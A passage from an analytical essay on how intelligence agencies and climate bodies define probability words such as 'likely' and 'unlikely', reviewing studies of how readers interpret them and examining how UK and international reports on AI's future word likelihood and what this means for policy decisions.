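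American analysts call a 42% chance "unlikely", British analysts call it a "realistic possibility", and IPCC authors call it "about as likely as not". Because "unlikely" is a negative term and "realistic possibility" a positive one, allies who agree on the number could give their ministers different impressions. American analysts call an 85% chance "very likely", but IPCC authors call it only "likely".

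Other bodies define the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists a NATO scale on which "likely" means 60–90% and "even chance" means 40–60%. A British officer who judged an event 57% probable would therefore write "likely" in a national report and "even chance" in a NATO one.

Scales also change over time. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues) reproduces an older British scale in which "unlikely" meant 15–20%. The current range for "unlikely" starts at about 25%, so anyone who reads an old assessment using the current scale will get the wrong probability.

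The UK scale leaves gaps between its ranges, for example from 20% to 25%. Defence Intelligence's *communicating probability* (2023) explains that this avoids a false impression of accuracy. In practice, the gaps matter less than the lack of a term for an even chance. Every boundary is a multiple of five, so an analyst who rounds to the nearest 5% will find a term for every value between 5% and 95% except 50%.

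The IPCC ranges overlap because most of them run to the end of the scale. "Likely" means anything from 66% to 100%, so it includes everything that is "very likely", and an outcome with a 0.5% chance is "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". This is logically consistent, but it doesn't match how people talk. Someone who hears that rain is "likely" will usually assume the forecaster considered "very likely" and rejected it. On that reading, "likely" means 66–90%, the range that EFSA, the European food safety regulator, chose when it adapted the IPCC scale.

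If an analyst puts the chance of an event at 52%, the matching term on Kent's scale is "about even", and a reader who looks it up would find a range of 40–60%. The American term is "roughly even chance", which means 45–55%. The British scale has no term for 52%. "Realistic possibility" stops short of 50%, and the nearest fit, "likely", has a range centred on 65%, which is 13 points too high.

An IPCC author could accurately describe a 52% probability as "about as likely as not" or "more likely than not". The second phrase, an extra term for anything above 50%, sounds far more like a finding, but Mastrandrea and colleagues mention it only in a footnote. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* argues that the IPCC should use it routinely because it matches a standard of proof that courts apply.

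### Whether readers follow the scales

David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC scale on sentences from the panel's reports, such as a prediction that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent. *Verbal probabilities*, by Wintle and colleagues, summarises the results. In one study, 21% of people's best estimates fell inside the official range when they saw no scale, 19% when they had the scale in a table, and 30% when the range appeared in brackets after the term.

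The answers clustered towards the middle. On average, readers took "unlikely" to mean 44% and "likely" to mean 54%, although the official range for "unlikely" ends at 33% and the range for "likely" starts at 66%. In its review of this research, EFSA says the table slightly improved agreement, so the benefit seems to be small at most.

In another of Budescu's studies, participants could open the table through a link and did so about one time in eight. The overlapping ranges probably made things worse. The topic probably did too, since people's readings varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change.

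Wintle and colleagues therefore tested the US scale, whose ranges do not overlap, on sentences from US intelligence reports. They recruited 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, and split them at random into four groups. One group saw only the words. The second could click through to the full table, and the third could hover over a term to see its range in a pop-up. The fourth saw the range in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Each person read eight sentences and, for each one, gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought its writer meant.

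Only the brackets helped much. Without any scale, 59% of best estimates fell inside the official range, compared with 64% with the table, 65% with the pop-up and 82% with the brackets. Only 47% of the table group opened the table, and those who did opened it for an average of two of the eight sentences. This suggests that printing a scale once in a report, as the NCSC does at the top of its AI assessment, may not help readers much.

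This was an easy test of the brackets, because the researchers asked what the authors meant by a word while its range was printed next to it. Surprisingly, 18% of best estimates still fell outside that range. Some readers may have trusted their own sense of the word over the printed range, since even in this group answers for "likely" and "unlikely" tended to be more extreme than the US scale prescribes. Best estimates also varied more for the negative terms, with a standard deviation of about 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", against 13 for "likely" and "very likely".

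### How the measure of agreement changes the result

The share of best estimates inside the official range is the simplest measure of agreement, but it ignores how vague a word seems to the reader. It also treats a reader at 54% as a failure and one at 56% as a success when the range for "likely" starts at 55%. Wintle and colleagues mainly used a different measure, which compares the reader's whole range with the official one:

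overlap score = (length of the stretch that both ranges share) ÷ (length from the lowest to the highest point of either range) × 100

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, object that this measure penalizes precision. A reader who thinks "likely" means 60–75% is entirely within the US range of 55–80%, but scores only 60% because the two ranges share 15 points out of a total of 25. A vaguer reader who thinks it means 50–90% accepts probabilities outside the US range, yet scores about 63% because the ranges share 25 points out of 40.

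Mandel and Irwin instead divide the overlap by the length of the reader's own range. The precise reader then scores 15/15, or 100%, and the vague one 25/40, or 63%. They argue that an analyst who writes "likely" means only that the estimate lies somewhere between 55% and 80%, so a reader who settles on part of that range has made no mistake. That seems right if the aim is to keep readers within the official range. But the original score has merit if readers are meant to know how vague the term is, because the precise reader has wrongly ruled out 57% and 78%.

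The choice changes the scores a great deal and the ranking of the formats hardly at all:

| What readers saw | Overlap, *Verbal probabilities* | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimate inside range, *Verbal probabilities* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Pop-up | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

From the same people's answers to the same questions, a defender of the current practice of printing a table could quote 64% and a critic could quote 39%. The gain from the brackets over words alone varies less, at 34, 31 and 23 points. In Mandel and Irwin's analysis, the format accounts for about 21% of the variation in overlap scores that other measured factors do not explain (a partial eta squared of 0.207), and about 11% for best estimates.

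The higher scores are due to differences in data cleaning as well as the new formula. Wintle and colleagues replaced some missing lower bounds with zero and reordered answers that were out of order. Mandel and Irwin left missing values blank and excluded 190 cases in which the lowest estimate exceeded the highest.

Officials who accept the same range can still make different decisions. On the British yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of about 25% to 35%. In the earlier example, a £10 million defence against a £50 million loss was worth buying if the chance of attack was above 20%, so every official who follows the yardstick should buy it. If the defence cost £15 million, the break-even chance would be 30%, and two officials who follow the yardstick could decide differently because "unlikely" covers chances both above and below 30%.

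### Scales built from readers' own usage

If readers don't adopt the official ranges, an agency could set the ranges to match how readers already understand the terms. Ho and colleagues tried this with data from an international survey of over 11,000 people. They built scales from the answers of about 350 Americans per term and tested them on British and Australian samples of roughly 160 to 220 people per term.

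The researchers drew the boundaries in two ways. The first method used only best estimates and placed each boundary, such as the one between "unlikely" and "likely", where the two sets of answers crossed. The second turned each person's lowest, best and highest values for a term into a triangular membership curve, whose height shows how well the term fits each probability. If someone answered 50%, 70% and 90% for "likely", the curve rises from 0 at 50% to 1 at 70% and falls back to 0 at 90%, so its height at 60% is 0.5. The researchers averaged these curves across people and assigned each probability to the term with the highest average.

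The second method produced these ranges:

- very unlikely: 0–15%
- unlikely: 15–40%
- likely: 40–75%
- very likely: 75–100%

In the test samples, 43% of best estimates fell inside these ranges, and 40% fell inside those from the first method. The IPCC scale managed 27% in Britain and 25% in Australia, even though participants could see the IPCC table as they answered. (The Australian figure may be a misprint, because it lies outside its own confidence interval of 29–38%.)

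The new ranges are slightly wider, averaging 25 points against about 22 for the same four IPCC terms, which makes them more likely to include a reader's estimate. But most of the gain probably comes from better placement, especially for "very likely", which few readers take to mean 90% or more. The new scale would also let the IPCC call a 42% chance "likely", which is hard to defend for an event that probably won't happen. Even though the ranges were made to fit readers, 57% of best estimates still fell outside them, because readers differ too much for any single set of boundaries to capture their answers.

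Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with professionals, building scales from the ratings of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and testing them on 27 British analysts. The membership-curve scale matched 79% of the British judgements on average, compared with 56% for the older British scale and 53% for the US one.

That score understates how well the US scale matches analysts' judgements. The average includes 4% for "realistic possibility", which is not a US term, and rises to 60% without it. The scale also scored 0% on "remote chance", which it defines as 1–5%, and 12% on "almost certain", which it defines as 95–99%. The Canadian analysts rated probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, and the British task was similar, so an analyst who thought "remote" meant 3% would have had to pick 0% or 10%, both of which count as misses. When the researchers left out the two extreme terms,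 the US scale matched 81% of judgements, slightly more than either of the scales built from usage.

Wintle and colleagues also found that the US ranges fit ordinary usage fairly well. They asked 809 people what the seven US terms meant on their own, without a surrounding sentence. The answers matched the official range almost perfectly for "roughly even chance" and less well for "likely" and "unlikely".

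PHIA makes a similar claim for the UK yardstick, saying that it matches an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. Kucharski's online quiz only partly supports this. The median answers fell inside the official ranges for four of the seven yardstick terms. The median was 20% for "unlikely" and 5% for "highly unlikely", both below the official ranges. The worst fit was "realistic possibility", which had a median of 60% although the yardstick keeps it below 50%. Many readers will therefore think a British analyst who uses the phrase correctly means that the event will probably happen.

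### Confidence and likelihood

Besides the likelihood of an event, most of these bodies rate confidence, which concerns how good the evidence behind a judgement is. Two analysts can both put the chance of an attack at 30% and differ greatly in confidence.

Suppose one analyst has seen 3 attacks in 10 comparable cases and another has seen 300 in 1,000. Both estimate a 30% chance of attack. If the next three cases all end in attacks, the first analyst's estimate rises to 6/13, or 46%, while the second's rises only to 303/1,003, or 30.2%. An official who is able to wait has more reason to do so when relying on the first analyst, because new evidence could change the decision. PHIA accordingly describes confidence as a guide to how susceptible a judgement is to change. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis and how complex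 and volatile the situation is.

IPCC authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They combine the two into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them to state a likelihood only where confidence is high or very high, and never to use "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows. Forecasts about AI would often fall short of high confidence, so an IPCC author might give no probability for them, whereas a British intelligence analyst would give one and attach a low confidence rating.

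In everyday English, "confident" and "likely" have similar meanings, and readers mix them up. NIU (2024), a paper by the US National Intelligence University, reports that senior readers were confused when assessments put both in the same sentence. An official who reads "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" has to keep the high confidence separate from the low probability, and one who reads "likely, with low confidence" may lower their estimate of the probability. In 2013, a senior intelligence official told analysts to separate the two in some of the most important products. ODNI then used Directive 203 to ban combining them in a single sentence.

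Climate reports still combine likelihood and confidence terms. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes a sentence from a US government report that calls extreme heat "virtually certain to increase" and ends with "high confidence". Specialists also confuse the two. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* treats "medium confidence" as broadly equivalent to "more likely than not", although Mastrandrea and colleagues rule out reading confidence as a probability. The confusion is easy because confidence in a finding sounds like the probability that the finding is true.

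Probability and confidence may be less distinct than the official guidance suggests. NIU points out that the same things, such as the quality of sources, affect both ratings. It gives the invented example of a low-confidence judgement that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade Freedonia tomorrow, and calls it nonsensical because poor evidence could not justify near-certainty. That is true of a prediction that a country will invade, because invasions are rare. For the same reason, poor evidence can justify near-certainty that a country will not invade tomorrow.

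Analysts have struggled with the confidence ratings. According to NIU, agencies kept revising their guidance for years after the 2015 directive, and most reports appear to default to "moderate" confidence. When the rating rarely varies, officials can learn very little from it about which judgements to trust.

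## Whether reports should give numbers instead of words

A writer who puts "30%" in a report needs no scale to explain it. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but in writing they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount the episode in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, a study of what is lost through vague wording.

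A number would have prevented that misunderstanding. Opponents reply that numbers make guesswork look scientific and that analysts judge less well when they have to produce them. Researchers have tested both claims on national security officials, with mixed results.

### Words, numbers or both

Wintle and colleagues had shown that a range in brackets helps readers, but not whether the word beside it also helps. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tried leaving the word out. They gave 1,202 Canadians and Americans an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. The report included an analyst's judgment of how probable it was that half of the civilians would survive (or, in other versions, die). Participants saw this judgment as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), as the word with NATO's range for it, or as the range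 alone (60–90% or 10–40%). They then gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the analyst had in mind.

The table shows results for people who had just seen the full NATO scale. Overlap is the share of a reader's own range that lies inside the official range.

| What readers saw | Best estimate inside range | Average overlap | Average distance from middle of range |
|---|---|---|---|
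| Word only | 40% | 40% | 21 points |
| Word and range | 69% | 72% | 14 points |
| Range only | 69% | 75% | 15 points |

Readers who saw the range alone did just as well as those who saw it with the word. Among those who saw only the word, the median answer was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", and 37% answered within one percentage point of 50%, compared with 6% of those who saw only the range. About one in nine of the word-only readers also gave 50% as both their lowest and highest estimates. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people can't translate a likelihood term into a number at all.

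The wording of the test probably made the words look worse than they are. In Kucharski's quiz, the median for "likely" was 75%. In this test, participants read that "half" of the civilians were likely to die. With no percentage in the sentence, "half" may have drawn their answers towards 50%. That would not explain why the word added nothing to the range, since both of those versions also contained "half".

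The less numerate participants followed the NATO scale less well, so a scale of words does not solve the problem that defenders of words often cite, that many readers are bad with numbers.

### What rounding to words costs in accuracy

Numbers also let an agency measure how accurate its forecasts were. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

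Suppose the true probability of an event is p and the forecaster reports f. The event happens with probability p and otherwise does not, so the expected score is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (p − f)²

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so nobody can avoid it. The second is the penalty for reporting something other than the true probability.

Friedman and colleagues used this score to measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when words replace numbers. Their data came from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, with questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They took 888,328 percentage forecasts by 1,832 volunteers, replaced each one with the midpoint of the verbal category it fell into, and scored the forecasts again. On the 2015 US scale, for example, a forecast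 of 52% became "roughly even chance", or 50%.

They also tried coarser categories. The three-category version represents low, moderate and high confidence, which analysts often use as if they were probabilities. The two-category version represents phrases such as "we assess", which suggest only that something is more likely than not. The table shows how much worse the average Brier score became.

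| Forecasters | US scale, 2015 | Seven equal steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their percentage losses are so large partly because their scores were very low, so a small absolute loss is a large relative one. A few questions also raise the average loss. On the US scale, the superforecasters' median loss was only 1.7%.

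For most forecasters, then, the official US scale reduces accuracy very little if readers use it perfectly. Rounding to the midpoint assumes that every reader takes "likely" to mean 67.5%, the middle of the official range, but real readers' interpretations differ by tens of points. The calculation therefore measures only the accuracy lost by having just seven terms, and the total loss from using words must be higher.

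The results are also weak evidence of how precise a forecast for 2030 can be, because the volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, while foresight studies look years ahead. Practice, an hour of training and working in a team predicted who could make finer distinctions, while numeracy and education did not. This is encouraging because a government office can provide practice, training and teams.

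### A small penalty and a doubled risk

Accuracy scores understate the harm of vague words when an event is rare and severe. Suppose an analyst correctly judges that an attack has a 6% chance and writes "very unlikely", which means 5–20% on the US scale. A careful reader looks up the range and takes its midpoint, 12.5%. This worsens the expected score by (0.06 − 0.125)² ≈ 0.0042, from 0.0564 to 0.0606, a change few agencies would notice.

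If an analyst means a 6% chance of an attack and the reader understands 12.5%, the reader has roughly doubled the analyst's estimate. If the attack would cause £500 million of damage, the expected loss is £30 million at 6% and £62.5 million at 12.5%. The reader would pay £50 million for a defence that the analyst's figure does not justify.

The Brier score gives an error of 6.5 points the same penalty anywhere on the scale. But if the analyst's figure were 50% and the reader took it to be 56.5%, the reader would overestimate the expected loss by only 13%. For very rare events, a smaller penalty can accompany a much larger relative error. The lowest term on the US scale covers 1–5%, so no term covers a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe. If the analyst uses the lowest term for it and the reader takes that to mean 3%, the penalty is less than 0.001, but the reader overestimates the expected loss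 thirtyfold.

Some of these errors cancel out across many risks, because a reader who assumes the midpoint of 12.5% will underestimate a 19% risk described with the same term. A department may therefore get its total budget roughly right but still spend too much on some threats and too little on others. It would take a long track record to reveal the problem. Out of twenty such judgements, about one event should occur if the true chance is 6% and two or three if it is 12.5%, and that difference could easily be due to luck.

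### False precision

The most common objection to numbers is that they make analysts' evidence look better than it is. In 2007, the US National Intelligence Council said it avoided them because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance except in the analyst's conviction. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in 1976, but in 2015 it told its analysts that it "does not condone" their use.

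*Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) reports that nearly all intelligence organisations chose standardised words over numbers after the intelligence failure over Iraq. Dhami and colleagues summarise the reasons the review gives for this choice as misconceptions about probability and a belief that analysis is an art.

A subjective probability measures how strongly an analyst believes something, and officials need to know that strength. On the US scale, "likely" covers both 60% and 70%, so it can obscure the difference that determines whether a defence is worth its cost. An analyst who can't choose between the two can write "60–70%", which shows the imprecision and is still more informative than "likely".

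A more serious version of the objection draws on *Precision May Harm* (Horan, Manzini and Mariotti, 2018), a study of an expert who sends signals to a decision-maker. A finer scale always helps if the expert perceives values without error, but it can lead to worse decisions under some conditions if the expert perceives them with error.

Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into seven equal steps and rounded the tournament forecasts to the midpoint of each step. For ordinary forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts (below about 14% or above 86%) slightly improved the median score. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is 7%, for example, benefits because rounding moves the forecast to about 7%. For superforecasters, rounding the same kind of forecast made the average score 86% worse. This suggests that whether a number is falsely precise depends on who produced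 it, and an agency can find out only by recording numbers and checking them against outcomes.

### Whether numbers make analysts overconfident

All the tournament's forecasters used percentages, so the rounding study can't show whether they would have judged differently in words. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this directly in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. They asked 208 national security officials, most of them military officers, how likely various statements were to be true, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Roughly half the officials, assigned at random, answered in percentages, and the rest chose from seven likelihood terms.

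The officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than those who used words. The researchers had to translate the words into numbers to compare the two groups, and two other methods of translation reduced the gap to 6% and 8%. Percentages led people to give more extreme answers, which were 26 points from 50% on average, compared with 19 points for those who used words. An official who is nearly sure may start at 100% and come down to 95%, but one step down from "almost certain" is "very likely", which can mean as little as 80%.

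For people answering quickly and without training, these losses are much larger than the 0.7% loss from rounding in the tournament. A department that simply told its staff to replace words with percentages might therefore get clearer but less accurate forecasts. But the worst assessors accounted for most of the gap. Among officials who scored better than the median, the format made no statistically significant difference. Some of those who used words may also have avoided "remote" and "almost certain" because they took these terms to be more extreme than the researchers did, which would have made them look more cautious than they were.

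A much larger study suggests that words do not protect officials from overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials would have done better by answering 50% to everything. Officials who answered in words were also overconfident, since statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time. They did better with statements they gave a "remote chance", 12% of which were true.

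The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were given. For example, some were asked for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others were asked the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. A foresight team that asks experts how likely one striking AI scenario is, without asking about the alternatives, may therefore get an answer that is too high, whether the experts give it in words or in numbers.

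Some of the officials first spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident. They scored 0.274 on average, better than the 0.291 for those who had not read this. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but their average was still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

These were quick survey answers, mostly about current facts, and finished intelligence reports may be better. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites a study that found a Canadian intelligence unit was underconfident across 1,514 forecasts. A team that spends weeks on an AI assessment may not make the same errors as an officer answering forty questions in a row, but it would need a record of numeric forecasts to know.

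### How numbers change decisions

If numbers create an illusion of rigour, officials who see them should be more willing to act and less interested in further evidence. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this with invented plans for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid. For the rescue, some participants read that intelligence analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were at a compound in Syria and "very likely" that special forces could retrieve them alive if they were there. Others read the same text with 65% and 80% instead. All participants rated their support for the mission, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

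Replacing words with numbers did not increase overall support for acting in any of the groups. In a second group of 199 officials, who saw only this rescue plan, average support was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. An online sample of 1,458 members of the public was also more cautious with numbers. In the main group of 208 officials, the overall effect on support was close to zero, although support for this version of the rescue fell by almost a point.

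The researchers don't know why numbers made people more cautious. The words may have sounded better than the numbers that replaced them. The researchers replaced "likely" with 65% and "very likely" with 80%, which gives a 52% chance (0.65 × 0.80) that the hostages are there and come out alive. In Kucharski's quiz, the medians were 75% for "likely" and 90% for "highly likely", the nearest phrase to "very likely", which would give 68%. The researchers also replaced "unlikely" with 35% for the risk of harming civilians, although the quiz median was 20%. Many people who read the words may therefore have pictured a safer mission with better odds. If so, the numbers made people more cautious because they implied a worse plan, and precision itself had little effect.

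Officials who see numbers may not always be more reluctant to spend. The experiment was about risky military action, where caution means holding back, but a cautious official might well pay for a defence against AI-enabled attacks.

Replacing words with numbers can also change decisions by removing a hint about what to do. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that likelihood terms conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers did the reverse. An official used to taking guidance from phrases such as "a real chance" may find "15%" unhelpful. For analysts who are supposed to stay out of policy, however, removing the hint is an advantage.

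### What analysts and officials want

Many officials say they prefer likelihoods in words. For *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught interviewed eight analysts and ten senior users of Norwegian military intelligence, mostly generals and admirals. Most of the senior users preferred words, though it was unclear whether they connected them to the official ranges. Ten interviews are weak evidence about officials in general, and most respondents to the Defense Intelligence Agency's survey in the 1970s liked percentages. A preference for words also doesn't show that people understand them. Kennedy, for example, did not object to the phrase "a fair chance" until the Bay of Pigs invasion failed.

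The officers' other requests would be easier to meet with numbers. Most wanted to see several possible futures if time allowed, each with its own likelihood and confidence rating, instead of just the most likely and the most dangerous. Published scenario sets such as GO-Science's leave out this information. All the interviewees also thought it important to know whether collecting more intelligence could change a decision. To work that out, an analyst needs at least a rough idea of the current probability, the probability at which the decision would change, and how far new evidence could move the estimate.

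Several officers complained that analysts supplied plenty of facts but hesitated to predict. Isaksen and McNaught think analysts may supply so many facts because they fear seeming uninformed. If some analysts also avoid numbers for fear of blame, that fear is partly misplaced. Collins and Mandel found that when forecasters gave an event a low probability and proved wrong, they kept more credibility if they had used numbers instead of words. Words were better for their credibility when such forecasts proved right, and the format made no difference for high-probability forecasts.

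### Brackets, ranges and charts

One compromise is to print a number beside the word, which suits readers who want either. But if the number is the word's official range, readers can mistake what it describes. Suppose a report states that fully automated attacks are "unlikely (25–35%)". The range only defines "unlikely", and every other "unlikely" event in the report would carry the same one, but a reader could easily think that the analysts had studied these attacks and estimated their chance at 25–35%.

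Mandel and Irwin therefore suggest dropping the word and using the range to express the analyst's own uncertainty. The analyst in the earlier example could write "about 6%, and probably between 2% and 15%". For a £500 million loss, an official could then calculate an expected loss of £30 million, with a plausible range of £10 million to £75 million. The wide range would show how weak the evidence is, which would address much of the concern about false precision.

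It is important to include a best estimate in the middle of a range. Mandel and Irwin cite research in which people who saw only a range tended to favour whichever part suited their existing views, and a best estimate reduced the disagreement. They also cite a medical experiment that provides evidence against keeping the word alongside the number. Patients who read that a side effect was "common", affecting up to 1 in 10 people, overestimated the risk far more than those who read only the figure.

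Several of the Norwegian officers liked simple graphics, and a chart can show many likelihoods at once. However, when Dhami and colleagues tested shading and line thickness on Dutch analysts and cadets, participants did not all read the lines the same way without a key. 81% took darker lines to mean a higher probability, while nearly one in five read the shading backwards or saw no pattern. 93% took thicker lines to mean a higher probability.

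The researchers also measured how closely people's answers followed the intended probabilities, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Words scored 0.80, darkness 0.77 and thickness 0.72, and only the difference between words and thickness was statistically significant. When a link appeared twice, participants gave the same answer 84% of the time for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness. A key would presumably show which way the scale runs, but readers would still have to judge a shade of grey by eye. If readers need percentages to interpret the shades, the writer could print the percentages instead.

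## Likelihood words in government reports on AI, and what they change for policy

Most official reports on the future of AI express likelihood in words, but few define those words. A British official planning for 2030 may read "likely" in both a cyber threat assessment and a set of scenarios, and find it defined only in the assessment.

### How the reports word the same future

The NCSC used the UK probability yardstick in both of its AI assessments, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and the May 2025 assessment of the threat to 2027. This lets readers see when the agency has changed its mind. In 2024, it judged AI "highly likely" (roughly 80–90%) to make it harder to patch known flaws before attackers exploit them. By 2025, the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days, and the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" (95% or more) reduce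 it further.

Judgements made on a defined scale can still be uninformative. After its opening summary and context, the 2025 assessment makes 28 judgements with a likelihood term. Fourteen are "almost certain", nine are "highly likely", and three are "realistic possibility" or lower. Some of the "almost certain" judgements could hardly turn out wrong, such as the one that organisations using AI will need to keep their security measures up to date.

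In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC also mixed likelihood with size. A table shows how much AI will help different attackers, and most cells give an amount, such as "minimal uplift". The cell on malware tools for the most capable states gives a likelihood instead, "realistic possibility of uplift". Readers can't compare the two, because the second means a chance of just under 50% and leaves the size of the uplift unstated.

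Neither of GO-Science's scenario reports includes a scale defining its likelihood terms. In *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), these terms include "almost certain", "highly likely" and "somewhat inevitable". The report attributes the "very low likelihood" of existential risk to "many experts", without giving a number or identifying the experts. In the June 2026 update, GO-Science puts the likelihood of each scenario out of scope but still makes predictions in its key findings. AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously" by 2030, and the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated". Readers cannot tell from the text whether "expected" is stronger than "likely".

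The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member countries, published its own set of AI scenarios in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It calls all four plausible and assigns no probabilities.

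They do rank the scenarios, but in places a busy official may not look. Near the end, they report that the experts they consulted expected AI in 2030 to match the two middle scenarios. Among their arguments against a stall, they write that further algorithmic innovations are "likely" to advance AI by 2030. The executive summary includes neither point.

Over 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio produced the broadest of these documents, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They write that a clear understanding of AI risks will let institutions "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood". That is hard to do for some of the worst risks. Experts' views on the likelihood of AI systems escaping human control "vary widely", according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary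 on the law blog Inside Privacy. That phrase could describe a range of 0.1% to 1% or of 1% to 50%, which would call for different policies.

The table shows what an official would find in each document about future AI progress.

| Document | Wording on AI progress |
|---|---|
| NCSC, 2024 | Assumes "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" over two years |
| NCSC, 2025 | "Technical surprise is likely" |
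| GO-Science, 2025 | "Almost certain" that the most advanced AI gets more capable over the next few years |
| GO-Science, 2026 | Capabilities "will continue to increase" |
| Hobbs and colleagues, 2026 | A stall, a slowdown, continued progress and acceleration are all "plausible" |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | "Plausible" that progress slows or plateaus, continues, or accelerates |

Of the two 2026 scenario sets, only the one by Hobbs and colleagues includes a future in which AI stalls, with AI in 2030 about as capable as it was in 2025. In the GO-Science update, even the lowest capability score stands for systems "substantially more capable" than today's. GO-Science has in effect judged a stall too improbable to plan for, although it says it does not estimate likelihoods.

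### When a word decides the policy

The rule behind the earlier example of the £10 million defence works for any probability p, loss L and cost C. The official should act when:

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L

If a measure costs 1 and would avert a loss of 20, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/20, or 5%. Analysts describe the event as "highly unlikely" in their report. An official who takes that to mean 2% expects a loss of 0.02 × 20 = 0.4, less than the cost of the measure, and declines. An official who follows the UK yardstick, which puts the phrase at about 10–20%, expects a loss of 2 to 4 and acts.

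Both officials trust the analysts and do the arithmetic correctly. In Kucharski's online quiz, the median reading of "highly unlikely" was 5%, which is exactly the threshold here, and the middle 80% of readings ran from 1% to 20%. Ordinary readers would therefore split fairly evenly over whether to buy the protection.

The yardstick is precise enough to decide this case because the whole range for "highly unlikely" is above 5%. Its terms are too broad when the loss is extreme. If a measure that costs 1 would avert a loss of 1,000, the threshold for acting is a probability of 0.1%. The lowest term on the yardstick, "remote chance", covers everything from just above zero to about 5%, so two officials who both follow the scale could still disagree about whether to act.

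Most arguments about existential risk from AI concern probabilities and losses of this kind. If the threshold for acting is 0.1%, an official who reads GO-Science's undefined "very low likelihood" as 0.01% should do nothing, while one who reads it as 1% should act.

This rule simplifies real decisions. Few measures avert the whole loss, and if this one averted only half of it, the threshold would double to 10%. An official can also wait for better evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this choice the "evidence dilemma" because governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait may leave society exposed. The number an official reads into a likelihood word affects this choice too. An official who starts at 2% needs strong new evidence to cross a 5% threshold and so sees little harm in waiting, while one who starts at 15% thinks each month of delay is dangerous.

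No study seems to have given AI policymakers one of these reports and measured what probabilities they took from it or what they then decided. Researchers have asked policy officers what likelihood terms mean and have given national security officials invented military plans. GO-Science commissioned a small, quick study of how its 2023 scenarios came across, including how plausible people found them, but the participants were members of the public.

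The example of the two officials is therefore an inference from other readers. The inference seems fairly safe, since intelligence analysts, physicians and the general public all disagree about what these words mean, and officials working on AI policy probably do too. It is much less clear how often the disagreement changes a policy. Decisions also depend on committees, budgets and ministers, and that process might cancel out individual differences or simply favour the most senior person's reading. A trial would be feasible, because GO-Science reports that departments across government already use its scenarios to stress-test policies. Half of the teams could receive a version with probabilities, and their recommendations could be compared with those of the other teams.

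### Scoring the NCSC's judgements

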